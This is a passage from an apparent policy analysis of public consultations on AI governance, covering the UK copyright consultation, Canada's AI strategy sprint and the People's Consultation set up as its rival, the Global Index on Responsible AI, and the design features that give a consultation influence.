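In March 2026 the UK government dropped its preferred option, an opt-out copyright exemption for AI, and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said it no longer had one (Computer Weekly, *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*, 2026). The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the change to strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries.

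This case comes closest of all these cases to passing the fourth step. Ministers had publicly favoured a policy, most respondents rejected it, and the government cited their opposition as a reason for dropping it. But the 88% did not get what they wanted. The government decided not to change copyright law until it had better evidence, so the immediate result was the option that 7% had chosen.

The White Paper consultation may have achieved less partly because its respondents were asking a reluctant government to pass a law, whereas the copyright campaigners only had to stop one. Delaying a contested change is usually easier for ministers than drafting a bill and finding time for it in Parliament.

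The copyright consultation also drew many more responses, 11,520 in all, but numbers alone probably did not decide the matter. More than 3,000 used or built on templates campaigners had circulated, so they were evidence of a well-organised campaign more than a source of new arguments. Officials analysing the White Paper consultation had also noted identical or very similar letters about copyright from creative industry groups.

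These groups also had the advantage of representing large industries that the government wanted to grow, and they could point to specific work that AI companies were using without payment. The government's plan also had few defenders. Most technology companies that replied supported some kind of copyright exception, but some AI developers and researchers thought the opt-out would make Britain less attractive than countries with looser rules.

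Pressure from Parliament was probably just as important. While the consultation was open, copyright and AI became a major topic in debates on a data bill. The House of Lords wanted to add copyright provisions, and the two Houses sent the bill back and forth, according to *AI and Copyright*, by the law firm Wiggin. The government eventually accepted a legal duty to assess the economic effects of all four options and publish a report on them by 18 March 2026. It therefore had to examine its preferred option in public, and it found the evidence for change uncertain.

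Ministers had also admitted that stating a preference was a mistake, according to *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026), by another law firm, Slaughter and May. It may have been a mistake for ministers, because it united their opponents, but it was useful to respondents, who knew what the government intended and could argue against it. If officials don't state their preference, the public has less to argue against, and outsiders can't tell afterwards whether the consultation changed it.

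### Canada's 30-day consultation and its rival

Canada's consultation on its next AI strategy drew about as many responses as the UK copyright consultation, but the Canadian government gave a less informative account of them. The consultation ran online from 1 to 31 October 2025. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) reports more than 11,300 participants, who gave more than 64,600 answers to 26 questions. A government-appointed task force of 28 people also contributed.

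More than 160 organisations and individuals signed an open letter against Canada's AI strategy consultation, which the government called a "national sprint". OpenMedia's *Canada’s Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* criticised the survey for including almost no questions about harms. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, argued that short deadlines favour people with time and resources and are especially hard for small businesses and civil society groups to meet. The government did not extend the deadline for the public.

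Officials used four AI models to sort the answers into themes. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) identifies them as products of Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models let the department process a very large number of answers quickly, but companies with an interest in the strategy had built the tools that helped summarise what people thought of AI. In Britain, 80 officials read more than 11,000 responses. This took much longer, but it shows that people can do the work if a government is willing to pay for it.

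The Canadian government published the summary of its national AI strategy consultation on 2 February 2026. The summary's themes included safety-focused research, risk-based regulation and Canadian control of AI infrastructure, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026). BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* noted that the summary did not make clear who held each view, or how many people did. BetaKit's later analysis of the responses, *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, found a tension between hopes for economic growth and worries about risk. A government spokesperson did not comment on how officials had weighted the responses.

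Critics of the sprint ran their own exercise, the People's Consultation on AI. The organisers accepted anything from notes of a neighbourhood discussion to an expert paper, and provided materials to help groups write together, according to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI*. One supporter, Cynthia Khoo, argued in Citizen Lab's *People’s Consultation on AI Now Accepting Submissions* (2026) that the people hit hardest by technology often see its effects first but are the last to be heard.

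The People's Consultation on AI, a rival to the government's sprint, opened in January and closed on 23 March, eight days later than planned. It sent its submissions to the government, which had no duty to reply, and to several parliamentary committees, but they arrived too late for the official summary. The organisers published every submission, which the official summary did not, so anyone can compare the originals with whatever policy follows. But the exercise attracted people who already distrusted the government's process, so it may be no more representative than the sprint.

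### What the Global Index on Responsible AI measures

International rankings could in principle show which governments consult well. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method for the second edition of one such index, which assesses countries on 38 indicators in five areas, including labour, safety and the use of AI in public services. In each area, the indicators cover government policy, civil society activity and wider conditions such as the rule of law.

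One indicator covers government mechanisms for including civil society organisations in AI policy and governance. Researchers gather the evidence through a global survey and score this indicator separately from the four that cover civil society's own activity. The separation is useful because a country with energetic campaign groups could do well on those four and badly on the fifth if its government ignores the groups.

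Adeleke and colleagues place the indicator under the use of AI in public services, although its title covers AI policy in general. A government might have a good panel on chatbots in public offices and no forum on frontier models, as the UK did in 2026, and a single score would not show the difference. The index assesses whether countries are setting up the institutions that responsible AI requires. A campaigner can use it to learn that another country has a formal channel, which is a good argument for asking for one. A researcher would still have to follow individual requests through the four steps to find out whether the channel changed a decision.

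### Which design features help?

No one appears to have compared AI consultations that were alike except for one feature, such as an earlier start or payment for participants. Advice on design therefore depends on a small number of cases that differ in many ways. Governments that want to listen may also choose better designs, so the effects of their willingness could be mistaken for effects of the design.

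The best-supported way to give consultation influence over policy is to let participants see drafts. Civil society groups objected when the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice made it optional to consider risks to fundamental rights, and the final version partly reversed the change. The copyright consultation similarly told respondents clearly what the government planned to do. In both cases, people could object to a specific proposal and later check whether it had changed. But other pressures may also have affected both outcomes, and companies can use drafts just as well to ask for weaker rules.

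The argument for consulting early rests partly on logic, since a consultation cannot shape a decision that ministers refuse to reopen. Colombia's six-day turnaround and the UK's late pre-Summit events are examples of poor timing. But early consultation does not guarantee influence. Ministers kept their main position after the White Paper consultation, even though the policy was still a proposal, whereas the copyright consultation overturned a position they had already announced.

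In a feedback loop, a government tells people what it did with their views and why. This mainly lets people see the other steps. Because the UK government answered the White Paper responses topic by topic, anyone can see that most respondents wanted a legal duty and that ministers postponed it. Aaronson and Moreno argue that feedback also builds trust. They cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. The figure shows that trust is low but doesn't show that feedback would raise it.

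Feedback takes little enough effort to be worth providing anyway. A good reply would list the main requests, show how many respondents of each kind made them, explain each refusal and mark the changes in the text. The government should report again a year or two later. If it had done so after the pre-Summit events, ministers would have had to tell the people who raised bias that the institute would no longer focus on it.

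If a government publishes how it selects participants, outsiders can judge whose views it heard. Without the names of those who attended Australia's roundtables, for example, outsiders cannot tell whether they were a more varied group than the people who sent written submissions. There is no direct evidence that publishing this information changes policy, though it might make officials more careful about whom they leave out. Officials can publish participants' names and the selection criteria without revealing who said what.

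The evidence on payment is the weakest. Scassa's point about time and money suggests that paying small groups would bring in people who now stay away. Donors have helped some participants attend summits and UN meetings, but none of these cases shows that the participants changed a decision. Payment could make groups reluctant to criticise the department that funds them, so an independent body should probably distribute the money. A government that runs many consultations could test payment by offering it in a random selection of them and comparing who replies and which requests it accepts.
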